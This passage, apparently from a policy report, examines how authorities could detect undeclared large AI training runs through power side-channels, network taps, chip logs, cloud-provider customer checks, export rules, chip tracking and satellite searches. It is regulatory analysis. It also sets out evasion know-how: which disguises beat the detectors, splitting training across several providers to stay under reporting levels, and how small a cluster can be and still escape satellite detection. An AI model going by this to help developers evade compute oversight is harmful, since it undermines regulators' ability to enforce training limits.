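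Researchers can already distinguish training from other computing on single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training with 98% accuracy from readings that chips already produce, such as power and memory use. These readings need no new equipment, but an operator can falsify them, whereas inspectors can own and guard a probe.

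Disguised training is harder to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, and their improved detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% for the hardest disguise. Both classifiers relied on examples of training, so an operator who invents a disguise the researchers did not think of has an advantage.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, recording the permitted work on one H200 and flagging anything that did not resemble it. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training under five disguises. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, half of them within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the monitor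 may later miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and a real data centre would be much harder to monitor. His monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. If that rate held for 10,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would have to ignore most single alarms and look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which nobody has yet tested at that scale.

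Inspectors could instead put one power meter on the whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of the eight disguises they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute. The main limitation is that all the power data was simulated. Other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

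Even a perfect classifier would leave some legal questions open. In some newer training methods, a model produces many answers and learns from the results, so much of the work looks the same as answering users. An authority would need to decide whether that work counts towards the threshold before it could judge whether a company had classified it correctly.

### Monitoring the network

Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, and the finished model has to leave the data centre if the company wants to use it elsewhere. Inspectors could monitor this traffic with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Taps on the much busier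 links inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $5 billion data centre, that is less than $500,000 for the external links and about $10 million to $75 million for the internal ones.

Companies would object to inspectors reading their customers' messages or copying their models, so Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that gives inspectors only hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate the same code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code, and changing the file changes the code. The company keeps the data, and inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The company must then produce the matching data at a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

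Taps at the edge of a data centre would make it harder for a company to take a secretly trained model out of the building, but they do not show what the chips are calculating, so the company could still train it. Taps inside the building would reveal more, though the traffic there is so heavy that inspectors would have to sample it. An operator might also route data around the taps or hide it in ordinary-looking traffic, so inspectors would have to secure the building as well as the cables.

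Another option is to limit traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users in text, which needs little data, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. This would suit a data centre declared for inference only, but would be much less acceptable to a company that wants to use the same chips for training at night.

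### Logs kept by the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking companies' training records against logs kept on the chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally log the model weights in the chip's memory. The company would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the company for the transcript that accounts for each entry. They would then repeat part of the training to check that it produces the logged weights. If no transcript accounts for an entry, the chip may have been used for an undeclared run.

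Inspecting a small sample of chips can be enough because large runs need many chips. At 40% utilisation, a company with 10,000 H100s would need about 3,250 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors who examined ten of the company's chips at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. If the company spread the run over a year, it would need only about 800 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 36 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the logs are accurate and that the company has not kept any chips out of the sample, which is why Shavit also wants governments to track chips from the factory.

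By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's plan requires. Newer chips have not solved the problem. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote in their study of power draw that trustworthy monitoring software for chips did not yet exist. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores one way around this, timing test calculations to judge how busy a chip is, but those tests still run on the operator's own machines.

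Researchers have made more progress on the transcripts. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a protocol that links each step of training to the next in a continuous record. A cheat would have to break the record in many places, so inspectors who check random steps should find the fraud. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor that issues receipts for a chip's work and combines them into a broader statement about it. In principle, a company could use these receipts to show, without revealing the data or the model, that a run had stayed below a threshold. This works only for claims that engineers can define precisely, so it suits a compute threshold better than a vague requirement such as being "safe".

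### Trade secrets and readiness

The methods an authority could use today tend to rely on the company's cooperation or expose its secrets. Methods that would protect both sides are mostly still in development.

| Method | State in December 2026 | What the authority would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter formula | Ready to use | The model's size and the amount of training data, which many developers keep secret |
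| Hardware formula | Ready to use | The number of chips, running time and utilisation, which are usually less sensitive |
| Repeating declared work | In research; needs a secure facility that both sides trust | Code, data and weights, unless the facility keeps them from inspectors |
| Power monitoring | Tested on single chips; simulated for whole buildings | When the chips were training; detailed readings can also reveal a model's design |
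| Network taps | Components on sale; the gateway is only a design | Hashes, and the time and volume of traffic |
| Chip logs | Not built as a complete system | Hashes of the weights and transcripts |

Much of this technology is meant for rival states that do not trust each other's inspectors. A national authority could manage with less of it because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, greater access can often substitute for technology. If the law allowed it, an official could visit a data centre, read the software records that show which jobs ran on which chips, and compare them with electricity bills and customer invoices. The operator could still alter the records, but it would have to alter all of them consistently, and its engineers would have to tell the official the same story.

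Greater access would let officials see valuable secrets, which could help a competitor or a foreign government if they leaked. An authority could reduce this risk by asking for totals first and requesting more only if they left too many chip-hours unexplained. A company with 1.2 million unexplained chip-hours might have to provide only its summary and electricity bills, while one with 10 million would have to open its job records to an inspector.

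## Requiring cloud providers and chip sellers to report

A law could require cloud providers and chip manufacturers to report their largest customers, whether or not those customers file anything themselves. If a developer has never filed, the authority may not know its name, or which company to ask for a data centre's job records. The developer's suppliers do know its name, because a cloud provider has to bill somebody for the chips it rents out and a chip manufacturer has to ship its products to an address.

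The authority could then compare the customers that cloud providers report with the developers that have filed. Suppose providers report 60 customers that rented enough computing to cross a threshold, and 25 of them have filed. The authority would write to the other 35. Many will turn out not to have been required to file, but the providers' reports are independent evidence that gives the authority grounds to question each one. Danish taxpayers rarely hid income that an employer or bank had also reported, and a developer would likewise gain little by not filing if its cloud provider had reported it.

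Such a law still relies on companies to file, but suppliers are easier to supervise than developers because few companies can rent out thousands of linked AI chips, and those that can advertise it. Suppliers still need supervision, however. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recounts that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

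### Know-your-customer checks for computing

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are and who controls them. Egan and Heim proposed similar rules for US companies that rent out AI chips, an idea Microsoft had already supported.

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider would first collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and check them against government registers. It would then identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer, however many companies stand in between. Egan and Heim borrow this definition from the one the US Treasury used for its register of company owners. If the customer sublets its chips, the provider would also look into the subtenants.

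Egan and Heim expected the register to help providers check what customers told them, but US companies no longer have to report to it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a longer study of what cloud providers could do for regulators, suggests borrowing the closer checks that banks make on risky customers, such as commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. This would be too expensive for every cloud account, but reasonable for customers that spend millions of dollars on a single contract.

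The provider would then measure how much computing the customer can use. It already has most of the information because it bills by the chip-hour. The hardware method converts those hours into total FLOP without anyone having to read the customer's code or data.

If that total exceeds a set reporting level, the provider's duties begin. With a large contract, this is usually clear at the outset. If a customer keeps extending a smaller contract, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the level, so that the provider can complete its checks in time. A customer that reached the level without passing the checks would lose access to the chips.

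Egan and Heim propose that providers report customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, such as those with unclear sources of money or strong links to a country of concern. That suits export control, but a filing rule needs a broader duty, because a developer with respectable investors and audited accounts can also fail to file. Providers would therefore have to report every customer above the threshold.

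Finally, the provider would keep records of whom it supplied and whom it refused. If a journalist revealed an undeclared model two years after its training, investigators could use the records to find out who had rented the chips.

### What a provider's report can establish

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100) for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, it could perform

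10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

which is just above the European threshold. At about a dollar per chip-hour, in line with the Commission study's estimate of training costs, the contract would be worth about $7 million. The customer would probably have to negotiate it with the provider's sales staff, so the provider could report it before training began. If the customer extended its rental week by week instead, and the reporting level were 10^25 FLOP, the provider would get the 50% warning on day 15 and the 80% warning on day 24. The customer would reach the level on day 29.

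The total is an upper bound on any single training run, because the customer cannot use the same chip-hour twice, but the largest run may be much smaller. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training, since developers try out many versions. If this customer did all its development on the rented chips, the final run would take between 2.6 × 10^24 and 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

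However, the total is a reliable upper bound only if the customer cannot exceed 40% utilisation. At 60%, using 8-bit numbers, the same chips could perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To be sure of catching every run above 10^25 FLOP, an authority would have to set the reporting level at about 2.3 million H100 chip-hours, less than a third of what this customer rented. Setting the level in chip-hours would also mean that providers did not have to guess at utilisation.

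Many of the customers above that level would be answering users' questions, running simulations or training small models. Others would be smaller cloud companies that rent chips wholesale and sublet them to hundreds of customers. None of them would have to notify the European Commission of this work, so a provider's report should lead to a letter asking about the customer's largest run, not to an accusation.

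Providers could remove some of these customers from the list by looking at how they use the chips. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that providers often already collect data on chip activity and network traffic to improve their services. But Heim and colleagues warn that misclassifying 5% of customers' work may be too much if each mistake reports an innocent company to a regulator. It seems safer for providers to report all large customers and let the authority ask about their work.

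### Customers that use several providers

Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, and some customers responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits. Developers could do the same with computing. The table shows three ways to obtain about 10^25 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation. The total level is 10^25 FLOP. The rate level is 2 × 10^18 operations a second, which is enough to reach that total in 58 days.

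| Rental | Total at each provider | Rate at each provider | Above the total level? | Above the rate level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for 30 days at one provider | 1.04 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^18 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 chips for 10 days at each of three providers, in turn | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^18 | No | Yes |
| 2,500 chips for 30 days at each of four providers, at once | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^18 | No | No |

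Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer could train part of a model with one provider, save it and continue with another. A reporting threshold based on rate would catch this, but not a customer that spreads its training across four providers at once. To detect that, the authority would need reports at a much lower threshold, say 10^24 FLOP, and would have to add together the computing bought by customers with the same owner. If a developer used a different subsidiary for each contract, detection would depend on how well the providers had checked ownership.

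Lowering the reporting threshold would cover more lawful customers. Egan and Heim expected few to fall just below it, because most used either far less computing or far more. But they wrote that in 2023, when they estimated that training GPT-4 cost $50 million and suggested a threshold near the compute it used. Reaching the European threshold now costs far less, so a larger number of ordinary companies may fall near it.

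Providers could also compare their customer lists, although US competition law may restrict what rivals can share. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. If every report went to one authority, rivals would not need to share lists.

Heim and colleagues doubt that many developers could split their training successfully. They reason that a new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold lies just above today's largest models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. This was a fair argument about the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP in early 2024, but it doesn't work for Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By July 2024, Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 405B with almost four times that much compute.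 A developer that wants a model of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP needs only two providers to stay below Europe's threshold at each. Splitting the work can make training slower and more expensive, but a developer with a strong enough reason to avoid being reported may accept that.

### The proposed rule on foreign customers

The United States started building a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for cloud computing, but only for foreign customers. In January 2021, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of people who opened accounts. The order was meant to combat hacking and did not concern AI training.

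In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their services to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. For this requirement, President Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. American developers had to report their own training, but their cloud providers did not have to report it. Heim and colleagues recommended that providers report on domestic customers too, so that officials could compare a developer's report with its provider's.

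In January 2024, the department proposed a regulation to put the foreign-customer rules into effect. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing it rented, and report large training runs. Heim and colleagues cite criticism that such broad checks would do little to stop hackers, would intrude on privacy and would make US providers less competitive. Their own proposal covers only the small number of customers that use enough computing to train a frontier model.

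The department does not appear to have issued a final version. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the legal basis for the training reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order at the same time, so the identity checks kept their legal basis. Without the training reports, however, those checks would give an AI authority nothing to compare with developers' filings.

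### Remote access to chips

In November 2026, the Commerce Department returned to cloud customers, this time because of export controls. US rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

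The department's new rule took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a significant volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which for an AI chip is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each number it processes. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

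At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers much smaller customers than a filing threshold would. It measures capacity rather than total use, so a customer cannot stay below the level by renting for a shorter time. It also adds together a customer's chips across linked sites, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing them.

Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by failing to ask questions. Holland & Knight explain that an exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns and controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the department expects exporters to keep records of these checks. Similarly, if a cloud provider could not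 establish who controlled a large customer, an AI filing law could presume that the customer owed a filing until the customer showed otherwise.

The rule also applies to chips already installed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres already serving such companies above the level have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

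However, the rule would do little to find developers who don't file. It would not reveal a French start-up or an American trading firm that trained a model above the threshold, unless the work was for a company from one of the listed countries. Exporters will also keep much of what they learn about other customers in their own files.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that renting out computing was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clear authority over such services. In a December statement from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), supporters of the Senate version said the bureau had "no authority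 to require a license" for remote use. A company challenging the new rule could cite both the bureau's earlier advice and the supporters' statement.

The House passed that bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

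### Developers that own their chips

Cloud providers cannot report a developer that does not rent computing from them. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could monitor and keep records of their internal computing, but this would still rely on companies to report on themselves. Heim and colleagues have similar doubts about providers with close ties to a developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They suggest direct inspections for companies that own their data centres, and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

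A chip seller is usually less involved than a cloud provider in what the developer does. Heim and colleagues point to proposals for a chip registry, which would require companies to report sales and transfers of the most advanced AI chips. Suppose Nvidia reported that it had delivered 20,000 H100s to a trading firm that had never filed. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 in less than five months. The authority could ask the firm what it had trained, even though no cloud provider was involved.

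A sales record shows only how much computing the buyer could have done, and that upper bound grows for as long as the buyer keeps the chips. After a year, the trading firm's upper bound would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, even if it had only run market simulations. The registry would also have to record resales, or it would lose track of chips once the first buyer sold them. Google designs its own AI chips, so the factory that makes them would have to report those.

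The United States does not appear to have a general registry of this kind, though some of its export rules collect similar information. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that recipients with US headquarters are exempt, but the exemption requires monthly reporting. Malaysia plans to go further on its own territory. Its trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

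Sellers can also learn a lot about how buyers use their chips. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. To apply that limit, Nvidia has to know who rents chips from its customers.

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted to a prohibited destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips themselves. A chip could, for example, exchange signals with a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds would show that the chip was within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That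 could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in Beijing, but not which Malaysian data centre it was in.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

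The Chip Security Act would help an AI authority less than its title suggests. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), applies only to chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one, so it would not locate a cluster in Texas. Rehman also objects that the bill allows audits to be merely "periodic", so an owner might have time to move chips before the auditors arrived. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

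On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips. The White House has added provisions to that bill on Chinese access through overseas data centres, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. Depending on their wording, these provisions could strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. Neither bill is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

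### Providers abroad

Most data centres are outside Europe. If the EU required cloud providers on its territory to report large customers, their reports would not cover a developer that trained a model in Texas or Malaysia and sold it in Paris.

Neither the AI Act nor China's Interim Measures requires cloud providers to report customers' training runs, although other EU or Chinese laws may require them to identify their customers.

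A government can try to reach foreign providers through the chips they need. Heim and colleagues describe a "club approach", in which the United States and its allies would restrict chip exports to countries that did not adopt suitable checks. Under the November rule, a data centre in Indonesia that depends on American chips already has to answer questions from its supplier. The approach works only while buyers have no good alternative. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it could also harm American chipmakers by giving other countries a reason to develop their own chips.

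Agreement between governments would be less coercive. The model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fall short. But most governments want to stop terrorists from moving money, while some might welcome AI developers seeking less scrutiny. Low taxes have drawn multinational companies to Ireland, and Heim and colleagues expect that light regulation could attract AI companies in the same way.

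### Privacy and competitiveness

Customers may object that they rent computing on the understanding that their provider will not spy on them. Providers even offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only the number and type of chips and the hours of use, which appear on the bill. That answers the worry about code and data, but a government that receives the reports could still learn that a company is preparing a large model months before its competitors do, and a leak would be valuable to those competitors. The ownership checks are more intrusive, because they collect individuals' home addresses and birth dates.

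Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect most customers, but a provider can hardly judge whether a customer owes a filing if it doesn't know what the customer is training. As another compromise, providers could send the authority only the customer's name and chip-hours, and keep the owners' personal details until the authority asked for them. The authority would then need a common reference number for each owner to combine contracts that share an owner.

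An American provider that reported its European customers to the US government could also face legal challenges, since European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which could then share some information with the US government.

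The competitiveness objection is that customers will move to foreign providers that ask fewer questions, so American providers would lose business and the authority would lose information about the customers it most wanted to monitor. Egan and Heim concede that a scheme confined to the United States could have this effect over time, so they want other countries to join. Nobody knows how many customers would leave, and Heim and colleagues call for research on it. A developer that needs 10,000 linked chips next month has few providers to choose from, but it will have more as other countries build data centres.

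Compliance would also cost money. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. But banks have to check millions of customers, and a scheme for large AI contracts would cover far fewer. A thorough check costing $50,000 would add about 0.7% to the $7 million contract in the example. The burden would be heavier for small cloud companies, which would have to set up a compliance office for a handful of customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that public agencies could support free, open-source tools for the technical work.

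A reporting duty that applied only to cloud providers would also favour developers rich enough to buy their own chips. A start-up that rented 10,000 chips would appear in its provider's reports, while a larger competitor that owned 10,000 would not. Some developers might then buy chips to avoid being reported. Requiring chip sellers to report purchases of a similar size would remove that advantage.

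## Finding undeclared computing clusters

Reports from suppliers would miss a cluster whose owner bought the chips before the reporting duty began, or bought them from smugglers. To find such a cluster, an authority has to trace the chips or search for the building that holds them. Both are much easier for a large cluster, so the authority's chances of finding one depend heavily on how small a cluster can be and still train a model above a legal threshold.

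### How large a hidden cluster has to be

At 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives these running times.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 years | 79 years | 0.1 MW |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years | 1 MW |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 10 MW |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 100–150 MW |

An eight-year run makes little sense while AI is improving quickly, because a competitor that starts later with faster chips and better methods will finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

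T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of computing per dollar, software efficiency and spending on training. The three quantities currently grow by factors of about 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year, which gives a limit of about 4.5 months. A developer needs about 21,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time, and about 2,100 to reach 10^25. Rahman estimates that the limit would rise to about two years if governments restricted AI tightly enough to slow all three trends. A cluster of 3,900 H100-equivalents could then reach 10^26 FLOP.

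A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is small by current standards. The largest AI data centre by computing capacity in the public records of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The smaller cluster, if hidden, would have less than 1% of that capacity but could still pass New York's threshold within a year.

### Accounting for the chips

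An authority can start from the number of AI chips in the world and subtract those whose owners it knows. Koopmanschap and Barten do this in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), using Epoch AI's figures. Of 20.2 million chips produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

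The last step is a judgement. If investigators traced 90% of the 4.5 million chips, 450,000 would remain, and if they traced half, 2.25 million would. Either number is far more than a violation requires. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, a cluster of 450,000 would pass 10^26 FLOP in less than a week. The missing chips are unlikely to all be in one building, but a million of them could fill 100 clusters of 10,000. An authority relying on counting alone would have to account for all but 0.05% of the world's chips to rule out even one such cluster.

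A known owner can also hide chips. If a company owns 500,000 chips and keeps 20,000 of them in an undeclared building, the count would still include all 500,000 as traced. The figure of a million is therefore an upper limit only on what unknown owners could hold.

Counting works better for chips that manufacturers have not made yet. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Scher and Thiergart recommend relying mainly on tracking chips through this supply chain, and less on finding secret data centres. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, searches would have to find only the older ones.

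More chips leave the factories untracked every month. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that smuggled chips may leave no trace in sales or financial records, and that governments expecting future limits might secretly stockpile chips. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier. But a hidden training run depends on the absolute number of missing chips, which can grow even while their share of the total falls.

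### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten also rate the ways of finding a building full of chips. In each cell of the table, the first rating is for a site that nobody is trying to hide, and the second for one that its owner is actively hiding.

| Method | Access needed | 100 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, visible and infrared | None | Fails / fails | Fails / fails | Works / fails | Works / partly works |
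| Images from aircraft and drones | Airspace | Fails / fails | Partly works / fails | Works / fails | Works / partly works |
| Electricity records | Help from utilities | Fails / fails | Partly works / fails | Partly works / fails | Works / partly works |
| Permits, sales records and human sources | Varies | Partly works / uncertain | Partly works / uncertain | Works / uncertain | Works / uncertain |

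The last row is uncertain because it depends on what intelligence agencies can do, which is hard to judge from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the boundary at 10,000 is based on a single open study, and that researchers have done little work on concealment. They conclude that a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

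### Satellite and thermal images

Satellites can photograph the equipment that cools a computing cluster, even though the chips are hidden inside a building. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 MW of heat, and removing it usually takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with rows of them stands out.

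A site a tenth as large can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor cooling units look like the ones on 43% of US commercial buildings.

The boundary at 10,000 is based on a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all of those below, but there were only four of them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres, which could matter more in a search than the data centres it missed. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings, inspectors would have to visit 1,000 buildings that are not data centres.

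Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but they also show only the outside of a building. Foreign governments can deny them airspace, though this doesn't affect a national authority searching its own territory.

Infrared cameras measure surface temperature, which can show whether a building is in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is optimistic about this method because AI chips give off so much heat that large sites generally have distinctive thermal signatures. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across, compared with about 100 metres for the older Landsat-8. But factories and cold stores also give off heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth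 with Satellite Imagery* still lists thermal images of working data centres as a subject for future research.

### What public searches have found

The best public test of these methods is Epoch AI's effort to map the world's AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put the figure at 15% in November 2025, so a small team roughly tripled its coverage in about a year.

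Much of the missing half is absent because Epoch AI chose to concentrate on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and left out most of those that opened before 2024. But it acknowledges that some data centres appear in no news report, rumour or existing database, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a great deal of computing. A site just under 100 MW could hold more than 60,000 H100s and reach 10^26 FLOP in under seven weeks.

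Epoch AI usually begins its searches with a tip. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, its analysts searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land and matched the buildings there to a known Amazon site in Indiana. They look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. This method can fail even at large sites, because Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside. It can hold tens of thousands of chips, well above the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellite images as effective.

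The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long studied nuclear sites from satellite images, doubts that an analyst could reliably find large data centres without knowing roughly where to look, because many of the buildings are too generic. Searching everywhere would also be expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing the whole of Texas once would cost at least $10 million at list prices. Epoch AI wants a resolution of 30 centimetres or better to count cooling fans, and the cheapest images might not be that sharp.

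Once analysts know where a site is, they can measure it fairly well. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates the capacity of each from the number and size of its fans, and calculates

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit stated. In general, Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Larger mistakes are possible. Its model gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

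An error by a factor of 1.4 matters little in a search. If analysts estimated a site at 10,000 H100-equivalents and it really had 7,000 or 14,000, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 410 or 210 days, and the authority would want to question the owner either way. The estimate could not prove a violation, though, because it gives only the site's capacity.

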